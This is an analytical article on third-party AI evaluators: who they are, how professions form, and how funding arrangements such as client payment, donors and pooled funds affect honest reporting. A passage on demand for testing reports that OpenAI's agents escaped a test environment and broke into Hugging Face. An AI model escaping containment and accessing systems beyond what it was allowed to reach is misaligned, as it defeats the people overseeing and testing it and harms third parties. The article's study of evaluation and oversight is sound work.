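# Professional standing and credibility of third-party AI evaluators

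## Who evaluates AI systems, and what makes an occupation a profession

Third-party AI evaluators are organisations, other than the developer or its customers, that test AI systems or assess the companies behind them. Some are non-profit research groups with a few dozen staff. Others are start-ups, certification bodies or accounting firms, and several governments run institutes that do comparable work. AI companies cite evaluators' findings when they release new models, and American legislators have begun to include evaluators in laws. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes them as "a new class of professionals".

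In professions such as medicine and law, people must qualify before they practise, and a governing body can strike them off. As of October 2026, AI evaluators need no qualification, and no professional body can stop them from working. The field may be turning into something like medicine or law, or into a supplier industry whose customers set the terms.

### Evaluation, audit and assurance

An evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The tester typically gives the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses, as researchers explain in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. One evaluation might measure how much a model knows about dangerous biology, and another might look for lying or for actions that nobody asked the model to take. If the results show that a model is very good at hacking, its developer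 may make it refuse certain requests from the general public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses AI systems and the organisations that run them. The narrower sense has the advantage of keeping evaluation separate from auditing.

An audit is a check of a company's claims or practices against a stated standard by someone independent of the company. For example, a developer might promise in its safety policy to test every model for hacking skills before release. An outside group that runs its own hacking tests on the model is evaluating it, while one that checks the company's records to see whether the promised tests took place and the right people saw the results is auditing the company. Audits therefore rely on documents and interviews, and they need a promise or rule specific enough to break.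 Brundage and colleagues point out that verifying a company's claims is worth little when the claims are trivial, such as "we thought about safety before deploying this system".

Assurance is the wider work of giving other people justified confidence in a system, and it includes audits, tests and certificates. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the term to accountancy, from which it later spread to cyber security and quality management. The guidance divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the risks, and communicating the result to people who need to rely on it. It also describes work done without standards as "advice, not assurance".

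Much testing of the most capable models, known as frontier models, does not meet that condition. The Frontier Model Forum, through which leading AI developers cooperate on safety, acknowledges that technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities are lacking and that different assessors' results are hard to compare. By the British criterion, then, an evaluator who reports that a model would be of little use to a bioterrorist has given an expert opinion, though it may be a very good one. It also matters how much an assessor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest, while only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

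Standards bodies classify assessments by who does them. BSI, the British national standards body, says a first, second or third party may do conformity assessment (showing whether something meets specified requirements). The first party makes or supplies the thing being assessed, such as an AI company that tests its own model and publishes the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a release. A second party has a user's interest in it, such as a hospital that tries out a diagnostic model before buying it. A third party has no part in the sale. METR, a Californian non-profit, was a third party when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September 2026.

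An assessor that is not a party to the sale is not necessarily neutral. When ISO (2020), the international standards organisation, revised its vocabulary for conformity assessment, it added separate entries for "impartiality" and "independence". Independence is freedom from another organisation's control, and impartiality is objectivity about the result. An evaluator with its own board and budget may still hope to be invited to test next year's model, and that hope can affect its impartiality.

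The AI companies' own description of third-party work does not clearly separate independent assessors from suppliers. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, lists three functions for outside assessors: confirming a developer's results, for example by re-running its tests; checking a safety claim by methods of their own choosing; and supplementing the developer's staff, by designing a specialised test or helping in a busy period. A firm that performs the third function is closer to a subcontractor than to a third party as standards bodies use the term, even if the system card lists it beside the other assessors.

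### The organisations

Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, with an estimated 12,500 employees. The British count is higher because it includes firms that sell software tools for monitoring and governance, and third-party assessors make up a relatively small part of that market. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

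The best known of those are non-profit research groups, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) estimates the length of tasks that AI agents, systems that carry out many steps without supervision, can complete. It also reviews developers' assessments of their own risks. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. Donors supply most of its money, and METR says a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Transluce's head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology.

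Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, used to be a non-profit, and Brundage and colleagues still described it as one in January 2026. On 20 January Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, a charity that had served as its legal home, to become a public benefit corporation, an American form of for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It said that demand for its evaluations was growing and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it at scale. It raised money from venture investors and set up a separate team to sell tools that monitor AI coding agents. To protect its purpose, it reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" independent of the company and its funders, and will reserve a second when the board grows to six. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

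The board seats are a constraint that few start-ups accept, but they don't remove a commercial overlap. Apollo intends to sell its tools first to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, and some of the most likely buyers are the developers whose models it tests.

Other testers were commercial from the start. Vals AI, a for-profit start-up, builds benchmarks that measure how well models perform industry-specific tasks. CNBC (2026) reported that it had grown from eight employees to about thirty during the year. Artificial Analysis publishes comparisons of models by quality, speed and price. Irregular, a security company, tests models' hacking abilities and worked with OpenAI on its evaluation of GPT-5. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. All four are private companies, but legal form is a weak guide to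 independence because it determines who may keep a surplus, not whom an organisation depends on. A non-profit can depend on one developer for access, while a company that sells rankings to people choosing a model may need little from any developer.

Some evaluators are established certification and accounting firms. BSI, a royal-charter company without shareholders, offers an algorithm auditing service that checks whether a system performs as intended, using published technical standards for matters such as bias. It also publishes the British standards that such checks can use. Schellman is a privately owned American firm that certifies companies' management systems, including those for AI. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) are networks of separately owned national firms. Unlike the research groups, these organisations have licensed staff and long experience in handling clients' confidential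 information. But they usually assess how a company is run, which does not teach them how to test whether a model can write a working cyberattack.

Government institutes are a useful comparison because no client pays them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the American standards agency NIST. Both have tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding faults that the developers then fixed. But although they are publicly funded, they still depend on the companies' consent for access. In April 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly run the tests it needed to verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

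Demand for outside testing rose sharply in 2026. In July OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR staff helped write the account of the incident. In September Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, and the six technology companies that signed a voluntary White House accord pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Urgent demand can create an industry in months, but professions have taken decades to form, and sociologists disagree about what that process amounts to.

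### What sociologists mean by a profession

Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, examined the histories of eighteen occupations because he thought people used the label "profession" too loosely. He considered autonomous expertise and a service ideal more central to a profession than specialised skill, objective standards or even licensing. Autonomous expertise means that practitioners, rather than clients or employers, judge how to do the work. The service ideal means that practitioners put the client's interest ahead of profit when the two conflict.

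Wilensky found that the established professions had usually taken the same steps. People began to do the work full time. They set up a training school, which eventually joined a university. They formed an association, first local, then national. They campaigned for a law to protect their title or their work. Towards the end, the association adopted a formal code of ethics.

AI evaluation is taking these steps out of order. People do the work full time and have formed an association. California enacted two statutes about evaluators in September 2026, before any recognised school for them existed. The British government has asked a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics as one of its first tasks, with certification of individuals to follow. Wilensky saw newer occupations of his day depart from the order too, and attributed this to ordinary struggles for power and status, so the order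 alone proves little.

Wilensky argues that an occupation struggles to claim exclusive competence when its knowledge is too vague, because everyone thinks they can do the work, or too narrow, because anyone can learn it quickly. AI evaluators have an unusual form of the first problem, because they know more than the public does but not yet enough to agree among themselves. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Looking back on the paper in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) expected future occupations to mix professional and bureaucratic elements, and their associations to be hybrids.

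In *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), Magali Sarfatti Larson argued that nineteenth-century doctors and lawyers were selling a service that buyers could not inspect in advance. To get a good price, they had to make the service recognisable, which they did by standardising its suppliers through common training and examinations. The examinations also limited the number of suppliers. Larson called this a professional project, in which a group turns scarce knowledge into income and social standing. Sociologists use the term professional closure for excluding people who lack the recognised qualification from a line of work.

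Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that professions should be studied together because occupations compete for jurisdiction, an accepted claim to be the occupation that handles a certain kind of problem. They press this claim in the workplace, before the public and in law. They compete mainly through abstract knowledge, because an occupation with a general theory can redescribe a rival's problem as a case of its own. New technology creates work that no occupation has claimed, which neighbouring occupations then try to take over.

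Abbott's picture fits AI testing closely. A machine-learning researcher sees a dangerous model as something to measure, a security tester sees a target to attack, and a certification firm sees a management process with controls that may or may not work. Anthropic chose a team from the consulting firm Accenture for the first partnership with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access like that of its staff. This gave consultants work that research groups might have expected to do themselves. No single occupation is well placed to take over the whole field. In their evaluation guidelines for policymakers, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues call for specialists in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, along with scrutiny of the incentives inside AI companies.

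In *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001), Eliot Freidson described professionalism as a way of organising work, alongside markets and bureaucracies. Customers decide what work people do and how in a market, while managers decide in a bureaucracy. Under professionalism, members of the occupation decide, which they can do because they control its training, credentials and boundaries. Freidson presented this as an ideal type that no real occupation matches. He acknowledged that restricting who can do the work gives practitioners a privileged position, but defended it because people with secure livelihoods can exercise judgement even when customers or managers would rather they did not.

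Later scholars looked at occupations that had grown large without these protections. Daniel Muzio, Ian Kirkpatrick and Matthias Kipping, in *Professions, Organizations and the State* (2011), studied management consulting, where big firms had little reason to want a strong occupational body. Muzio and others described a newer pattern, corporate professionalism, in fields such as project management. Associations in these fields enrol firms as well as individuals and certify competence shown on the job. Their authority comes from employers and clients who value the certification, with little help from the state. The AI Evaluator Forum is closer to this pattern than to a medical college. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Its adopters are organisations, and adoption is voluntary.

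### A public bargain or a way to raise incomes

One tradition treats a profession as a bargain in which the public, unable to judge expert work, lets experts govern themselves and expects good conduct in return. According to *Professional Licensure, Organizational Behavior, and the Public Interest*, professions claim that their members will work conscientiously without supervision and that the profession will act against the rare member who does not. Larson's readers see the same arrangement as a business strategy described in flattering terms. The article offers them some support, since it reports that professions have traditionally sought, and often won, exclusive control of licensing, certification and the accreditation of training. Setting the examination also lets a profession control how many people can practise. Braum, who taught social work and planning, argued that industrial societies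 granted autonomy to the occupations that could make a convincing case for their specialised, theory-based skills.

The two readings are hard to tell apart from the outside because under either one we would expect schools, certificates and a code of ethics. We can distinguish them only when the occupation's interest conflicts with the public's. Relevant evidence includes whether the association expels a prominent member, whether it admits competent outsiders who would push fees down, and whether anyone loses a client over a finding and gets support from colleagues.

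A doctor's client is the patient, so loyalty to the client usually serves the public too. An AI evaluator's client, or host, is the AI company, but the people who rely on the result are outside the company, so loyalty to the client could be the wrong ideal. Financial auditing faced this problem long ago, and Brundage and colleagues take from it the principle that an auditor's duty to the public and to investors overrides the obligation to the client.

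There is a good argument that evaluators need more closure, meaning that only qualified members of a professional body could do the work. Kokotajlo told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. An evaluator who refuses a bad arrangement today may lose the work to a less particular one. If the body forbade its members to accept bad terms, an evaluator could refuse them with less risk of being replaced. This is Freidson's defence of professional privilege, and it is persuasive even if one accepts everything Larson said about incomes.

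Restricting entry to an occupation can make it easier for practitioners to refuse a client, but it does not ensure that they will. Accountants already had licences, examinations and ethical codes when Arthur Andersen, then one of the largest audit firms, failed in its audits of the energy company Enron. Restricting entry also has a particular drawback in a young field. Academics and civil-society groups can do evaluations now, as Reuel pointed out to NPR, and an early qualification might shut them out in favour of firms that already know how to obtain certificates. The UK government judged in 2025 that setting up a regulated body and a professional standard straight away could be premature.

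Six tests turn these theories into criteria an outsider can check. The weight of each test depends on the theory. Larson's followers, for example, give controlled entry the least weight unless the other conditions are also met.

1. Payment that does not depend on findings. An evaluator should be able to publish an unwelcome result without losing fees or repeat business, and free access to models counts as a form of payment. An evaluator who fails here is under constant pressure to abandon the service ideal.

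2. Disclosure of ties. Readers of a report need to know about the evaluator's investments, other contracts, friendships and job prospects at the company, and about any payment for sending clients to another firm. Disclosure does not remove a conflict of interest, but it lets other people discount for it.

3. Freedom to look and to publish. Wilensky's autonomous expertise means little if the company chooses which version of a model the evaluator sees, how long the test lasts and which sentences survive in the report.

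4. A codified method. Two competent evaluators who test the same model for the same danger should get comparable results, and a third should be able to find out why if they do not. In Abbott's terms, this is the knowledge on which a claim to jurisdiction would rest.

5. Controlled entry. Someone must be able to distinguish qualified evaluators from unqualified ones, through credentials for people or accreditation for firms. Who holds that control matters as much as whether it exists, since practitioners, governments and the assessed companies would each draw the line in a different place.

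6. A body able to discipline. It must have the power to investigate a member and to take away something the member needs, such as a licence or a place on a register. A code of ethics without such a body relies on the goodwill of the people it is meant to restrain.

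## Who pays the evaluators and how payment affects findings

Third-party AI evaluators can get funding from the company they assess, donors, investors or a government. Many people in the field would prefer a common pool outside the assessed company's control. The source matters because an evaluator who loses income by reporting bad news has a reason to soften it. Economists have measured this effect in pollution auditing and credit rating and found it was large.

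### The company pays

Under the client-pays model, the company under assessment chooses and pays its assessor. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture works this way. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. According to CNBC, Anthropic said it was paying directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". OpenAI is also finalising contracts with outside assessors.

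Having companies pay for their own evaluations is attractive because it doesn't require a new institution. A company that wants an assessment next month can sign a contract, and the business that created the risk bears the cost. Some legislators have settled for the same arrangement. New York City, for example, requires an independent bias audit of automated tools for hiring and promotion, but leaves the companies concerned to commission it.

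Critics doubt that assessors can be frank about the companies that pay them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" In Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* (2024), Senator John Hickenlooper warned that without a baseline standard, there would be a race to the bottom in which companies hire the cheapest auditor to tick off requirements.

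The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, which academics and industry figures launched in 2023, took a stricter position. Its founders wanted auditors to answer only to the public or a regulator and to have no financial ties to potential clients, according to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023). But at least two of the founders ran auditing firms, which depend on fees and could follow this rule only if someone other than the client paid them.

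### Donors pay

METR is the main example of an evaluator that refuses AI companies' money. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, CNBC reported, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years, while the 2024 figure comes from a tax filing for one year. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced a grant of about $17 million that October, which is more than all the contributions recorded for that year, so at least part of the grant must have been counted elsewhere. Even so, METR has far more money than it had two years ago, and it employs fewer than fifty full-time staff.

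The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED, raised that grant as part of $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND. METR also lists Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute among its supporters. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it cannot accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of these companies, as long as it excluded senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding.

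The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) also relies on donors. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded it to develop standards for audits that other organisations would carry out. Fortune reported in January 2026 that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would cover fourteen staff for two years. Its donors included the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, the non-profits Halcyon Futures and Fathom, the investor Geoff Ralston, and the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI systems. AVERI also accepted money from non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, which METR now refuses. Donations are not always disinterested, since an insurer that needs audits to price its policies has a commercial interest in more audits being done.

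Donors have little reason to care whether a particular company gets a good report, unless they own part of it, as some donors in this field do. They are more likely to influence which risks an organisation studies. Many give because they fear a catastrophe, so an evaluator that kept finding little danger might struggle to raise money. That would push evaluators towards alarm, whereas a paying client would be expected to push them towards reassurance. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and METR does publish results that do not fit this pattern. In one study, it tested whether AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model more cheaply than people could, and the agents did poorly.

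Evaluators funded by donations also compete with AI companies for staff. Barnes wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at those companies, where pay had risen steeply. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported that in 2026 she was still struggling to hire enough researchers after the new funding, so money was apparently no longer the main obstacle.

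### What free access is worth

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give METR free access to their models, along with tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for use. METR's staff use the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Barnes counted the free access among METR's conflicting incentives.

METR does not publish a value for its model use, but the cost of individual tests gives a rough idea. In its study of AI agents and model training, METR let each run spend up to $10,000 on computing and operating costs, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The study included six models, so one run of each at that limit would cost $60,000. Other tests are much cheaper. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, reports that 21,730 runs across nine models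 and nine benchmarks cost about $40,000 in total. Based on these figures, a busy evaluator might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars a year on models, and perhaps a few million if its staff also use them for everyday programming. These are guesses, but an organisation with $71 million in commitments could probably afford either amount.

METR could not buy early access to models. Once a company has released a model, anyone can pay to test it, but only the company can let an outsider test it before release, switch off its safeguards or see internal records. METR lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. It produced twelve in partnership with the developer, which was either OpenAI or Anthropic each time. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download. Even if METR started paying for its tokens, it would depend on OpenAI and Anthropic almost as much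 as it does now.

Some tests also need things that no AI company supplies. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that one outside tester said his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws on the exploit market to test models responsibly. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. A frontier company brushed off his concern and suggested that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. Testers who rely on the developer's budget may have to accept such an answer.

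### Investors and governments pay

Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, and the security company Irregular raised $80 million in 2025. Venture investors rarely care what an evaluator says about a given model, but they expect the business to grow, so it must eventually find customers. If those customers are AI developers, the client-pays problem returns, along with pressure to increase sales. Customers who are choosing which model to buy would be a healthier source of income because they want accurate results. Venture funding mostly delays the need for customers, which lets a start-up turn down an awkward contract while it still has cash.

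An evaluator funded by the government has no company fees to lose. Britain gave the predecessor of its AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023, which no company could withdraw after a bad result. But ministers have interests of their own. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus, and on the same day it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services. A government can therefore evaluate a developer while considering buying from it, although these events don't show that anyone altered a test result.

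### Why many clients might keep an auditor honest

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo set out an economic defence of client payment in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981). She defined audit quality as the probability that the auditor both finds a fault and reports it. Because learning a new client's business and changing auditors are both expensive, an auditor who already knows the business can charge somewhat more than the yearly work costs. The auditor loses this surplus if the client leaves, and so has a reason to keep the client happy.

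An auditor caught hiding a fault for one client may lose income from its other clients. DeAngelo treated this income as collateral for honesty. The more clients an auditor has, the more it stands to lose by protecting any one of them, so larger audit firms should be more reliable, other things being equal.

A simplified version makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose an evaluator has *n* clients, each of whom brings in the same income, and finds a serious fault in one client's model. If the evaluator reports it, the client leaves with probability *t*, so the expected loss is *t* times one client's income. If it conceals the fault, someone discovers this with probability *p*, and the evaluator then loses a share *s* of its income from all *n* clients. The expected loss from concealment is *p* × *s* × *n*. Concealment pays when

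*t* > *p* × *s* × *n*.

If a client is as likely to leave as to stay (*t* = 0.5), the chance of discovery is one in ten (*p* = 0.1), and a scandal costs half the evaluator's income (*s* = 0.5), the right-hand side is 0.05 × *n*, which reaches 0.5 at ten clients. With fewer than ten clients, concealment pays. The break-even number of clients depends heavily on the chance of discovery and the size of the penalty, as the table shows for *t* = 0.5.

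| Chance of discovery (*p*) | Share of income lost (*s*) | Clients at which concealment stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 3 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the difficulty for AI evaluation, which has only a handful of frontier developers. METR has piloted risk assessments with five companies. An evaluator with five equal clients would lose, on average, a quarter of the income from one client by concealing a fault, so concealment would be profitable whenever the chance of losing the client by reporting the fault was above one in four. With two clients, the threshold falls to one in ten.

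An evaluator could avoid this problem by selling to other clients as well. When clients differ in size, the incentive depends on the share of the evaluator's income that comes from the company under assessment. With the same values of *t*, *p* and *s*, concealment is profitable for any client that supplies more than a tenth of that income. Anthropic's contract surely supplies far less than a tenth of Accenture's revenue, so on DeAngelo's argument a consulting giant should have less reason to conceal findings than a specialist start-up. However, Arthur Andersen was also enormous, and Enron still mattered a great deal to the Houston partners who handled its account. A firm's size protects its judgement only if the people working on the account share in the firm's losses.

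The formula also assumes that an honest report annoys only one client. This is doubtful when there are only a few developers and they watch each other closely, because a harsh report on one may make the others wary. If each of the other clients leaves with probability *u* after such a report, the expected cost of honesty rises to *t* + (*n* − 1) × *u*. With the original numbers and a *u* of only 0.05, honesty costs 0.45 + 0.05 × *n* and concealment costs 0.05 × *n*, so concealment is cheaper however many clients there are. DeAngelo's collateral keeps an evaluator honest only if clients punish dishonesty more reliably than candour.

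Companies pay for financial audits partly because investors trust the auditor's name, so a discredited auditor is of little use to them. An AI developer that advertises outside testing has some of the same motive to choose a credible evaluator, because relying on a discredited one would make it look foolish. But no investor or regulator yet requires a particular evaluator's approval before a frontier model goes on sale, and a developer that dislikes its evaluator can often do without one.

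An evaluator can favor a paying client without deliberately hiding a fault, by testing less thoroughly, choosing milder wording or giving the client the benefit of the doubt. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that much of this bias is unconscious. In their experiments, volunteers valued the same company differently depending on which side they represented, even when they were privately rewarded for accuracy. However, many evaluators took the job because they worry about AI, and would lose self-respect if they favored a client.

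An evaluator that refuses fees still faces this calculation if it needs access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers and involved no payment, mentions efforts to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. According to a reader's summary of one footnote, posted in a comment below the report, companies could leave the process silently at any time, METR set a "relatively high bar" before contesting redactions, and it held back some unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stood by its conclusions despite these considerations, and it deserves credit for publishing them.

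### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on payment comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. A court-ordered scheme dating from 1996 required each plant with high pollution potential to choose and pay an accredited auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of different rules, which they described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new rules and left the rest to hire auditors as before.

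Plants under the new rules could not choose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid each one a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff then repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

When plants hired their own auditors, the audits greatly understated pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from chimneys, while repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, which careless measurement alone would be unlikely to produce. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported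 more truthfully when the plant had not hired them, so the difference is hard to attribute to the auditors' character.

Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters made most of the reduction. The effect was moderate, but the experiment did not change the plants' legal duties. Some of the worst polluters found it worth cleaning up once the regulator was likely to receive accurate numbers.

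However, the trial introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat checks and the accuracy bonus at about the same time, so we cannot determine how much each contributed or whether central payment would have worked alone. AI evaluation also lacks some of the conditions that made the trial possible. Plants had to submit to audits by law, and a second team could measure the same chimney in the same units. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is difficult to generalize results beyond the particular settings of a test. Two competent, honest evaluators might disagree about a model.

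A second team could still check part of the work by rerunning the same tests on the same version of a model, reading the logs, and confirming that a promised test took place. These checks wouldn't show whether the first team had chosen a sensible test, but they would catch invented or selectively reported results.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies sell opinions on whether borrowers will repay their debts. Until the early 1970s, investors paid for these opinions through subscriptions. Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While investors were still paying Standard & Poor's, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. The difference disappeared after Standard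 & Poor's switched, and its ratings rose most for bonds that were of lower quality or likely to bring larger fees.

Three decades later, the same agencies rated securities that banks had assembled from American home loans. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006.

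In *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010), Lawrence White attributes the greater damage issuer payment did in mortgage securities than in ordinary corporate bonds to the concentration of issuers, an explanation very close to DeAngelo's argument. Thousands of companies issued corporate bonds, so an agency could risk offending one of them. Mortgage securities came from a small number of investment banks, each of which brought a great deal of profitable business and could credibly threaten to take it elsewhere. Banks could also ask several agencies for a preliminary view and pay only the one whose rating they used. Frontier AI's concentration looks much more like that of mortgage securities than that of corporate bonds.

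In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch, the third large rating agency, gained market share, the two incumbents' ratings became more generous and less useful for predicting default. This casts doubt on the hope that an influx of new AI evaluators will raise standards by itself. If developers choose their own evaluators, a larger supply gives them more chances to find a lenient one. Hickenlooper had a similar worry about cheap auditors.

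Payment was not the only cause. The agencies also used mathematical models with poor assumptions about house prices and about how many borrowers would default together. An agency paid entirely by investors could have made the same mistake, and investors who already own a bond have their own reasons to dislike a downgrade. The ratings episode is therefore weaker evidence about payment than the Gujarat trial, although the 1974 change at Standard & Poor's is hard to explain except by payment.

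### Would a common pool solve the problem?

In a pooled system, many companies or governments contribute money, and a separate body pays the evaluators. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie fear that small AI assessors will otherwise come to rely on regular contracts from a single developer. Their precedent comes from Germany, where more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865. The association grew into TÜV, now a widely recognised system for inspecting everything from cars to medical devices.

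The precedent only partly applies to AI. A brewer whose boiler exploded lost his brewery and perhaps his life, so he had a strong reason to pay for a strict inspector. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people other than its developer, so a group of AI companies that designed its own inspection scheme would have less reason to make it strict than the brewers had.

The effect of pooled funding on an evaluator's honesty depends on who chooses the evaluator. In DeAngelo's terms, the aim is to bring *t*, the chance that an evaluator loses work for reporting honestly, close to zero. If every developer paid into a fund but could still pick its own evaluator each time, *t* would barely change, because an evaluator that reported honestly could still lose the next assignment. The researchers in Gujarat stopped plants from choosing their auditors as well as from paying them. Anthropic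 says that funding should eventually come from pooled sources but doesn't say who would choose the evaluators.

In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum's founding companies and several philanthropists created the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for outside research, including work on evaluations. The Forum, the developers' own industry body, took over running the fund in 2025. Whatever the quality of its grants, the fund does not meet the condition that the assessed companies should not control the pool.

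American legislators have tried before to stop companies from choosing the evaluators they pay. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board would have chosen the credit rating agency for the first rating of each structured financial product. The issuer would still have paid, but could not have shopped for a rating. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required that the scheme be studied first. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission reported on it in 2012, and the Commission never adopted it. Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement.

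Both objections carry over to AI. Evaluation methods change quickly, and an evaluator sure of its next assignment might keep running last year's tests. Random assignment also requires many evaluators with the same skills. Gujarat had many accredited auditors who could measure smoke, but very few teams can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and a lottery could pick a team that knows no biology. A fund could assign evaluators at random within each speciality, or let a panel choose on merit and publish its reasons, but a panel is easier to lobby than a lottery.

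Developers could still put financial pressure on a pooled fund. If five developers contribute equally, one that is angry about a report could leave and take 20% of the budget with it. A voluntary fund therefore shifts the pressure from the evaluator to the fund's managers. A compulsory levy would prevent developers from withdrawing their money, but it needs legislation, and a government that runs the levy will have views about which risks deserve attention. The levy would also have to spare small developers, which could be done by basing it on revenue or spending on computing.

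A simpler step would leave payment alone for now and raise the chance that concealment is discovered. The evaluator described earlier has five equal clients, a 50% chance of losing a client after honestly reporting bad news, and half its income at stake in a scandal. Honesty becomes its better option financially once the chance of discovery exceeds 20%. If a government institute re-examined a random quarter of reports and caught every concealment, concealing bad news would cost the evaluator 0.625 of one client's income on average, against 0.5 for reporting it. No institute would catch everything, and a scandal might cost less than half the evaluator's income if developers did not mind the concealment. But random checking would not require prior agreement on a levy or a lottery, and it would work for both donor-funded and client-funded evaluators. The checkers would need the same access to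 models and records as the original evaluators, and only developers can give access to unreleased models.

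## Hidden referral payments in pension advice, insurance broking and compliance audits

Anthropic has announced that it pays Accenture to assess its models, so readers of Accenture's findings can take the payment into account. In the early 2000s, many clients of American pension consultants and insurance brokers couldn't do this, because they didn't know their advisers earned money from the firms they recommended. Regulators exposed the payments in 2004 and 2005. In 2026 an anonymous critic made related accusations about security compliance auditing, the trade closest to AI assurance.

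### How a referral tie works

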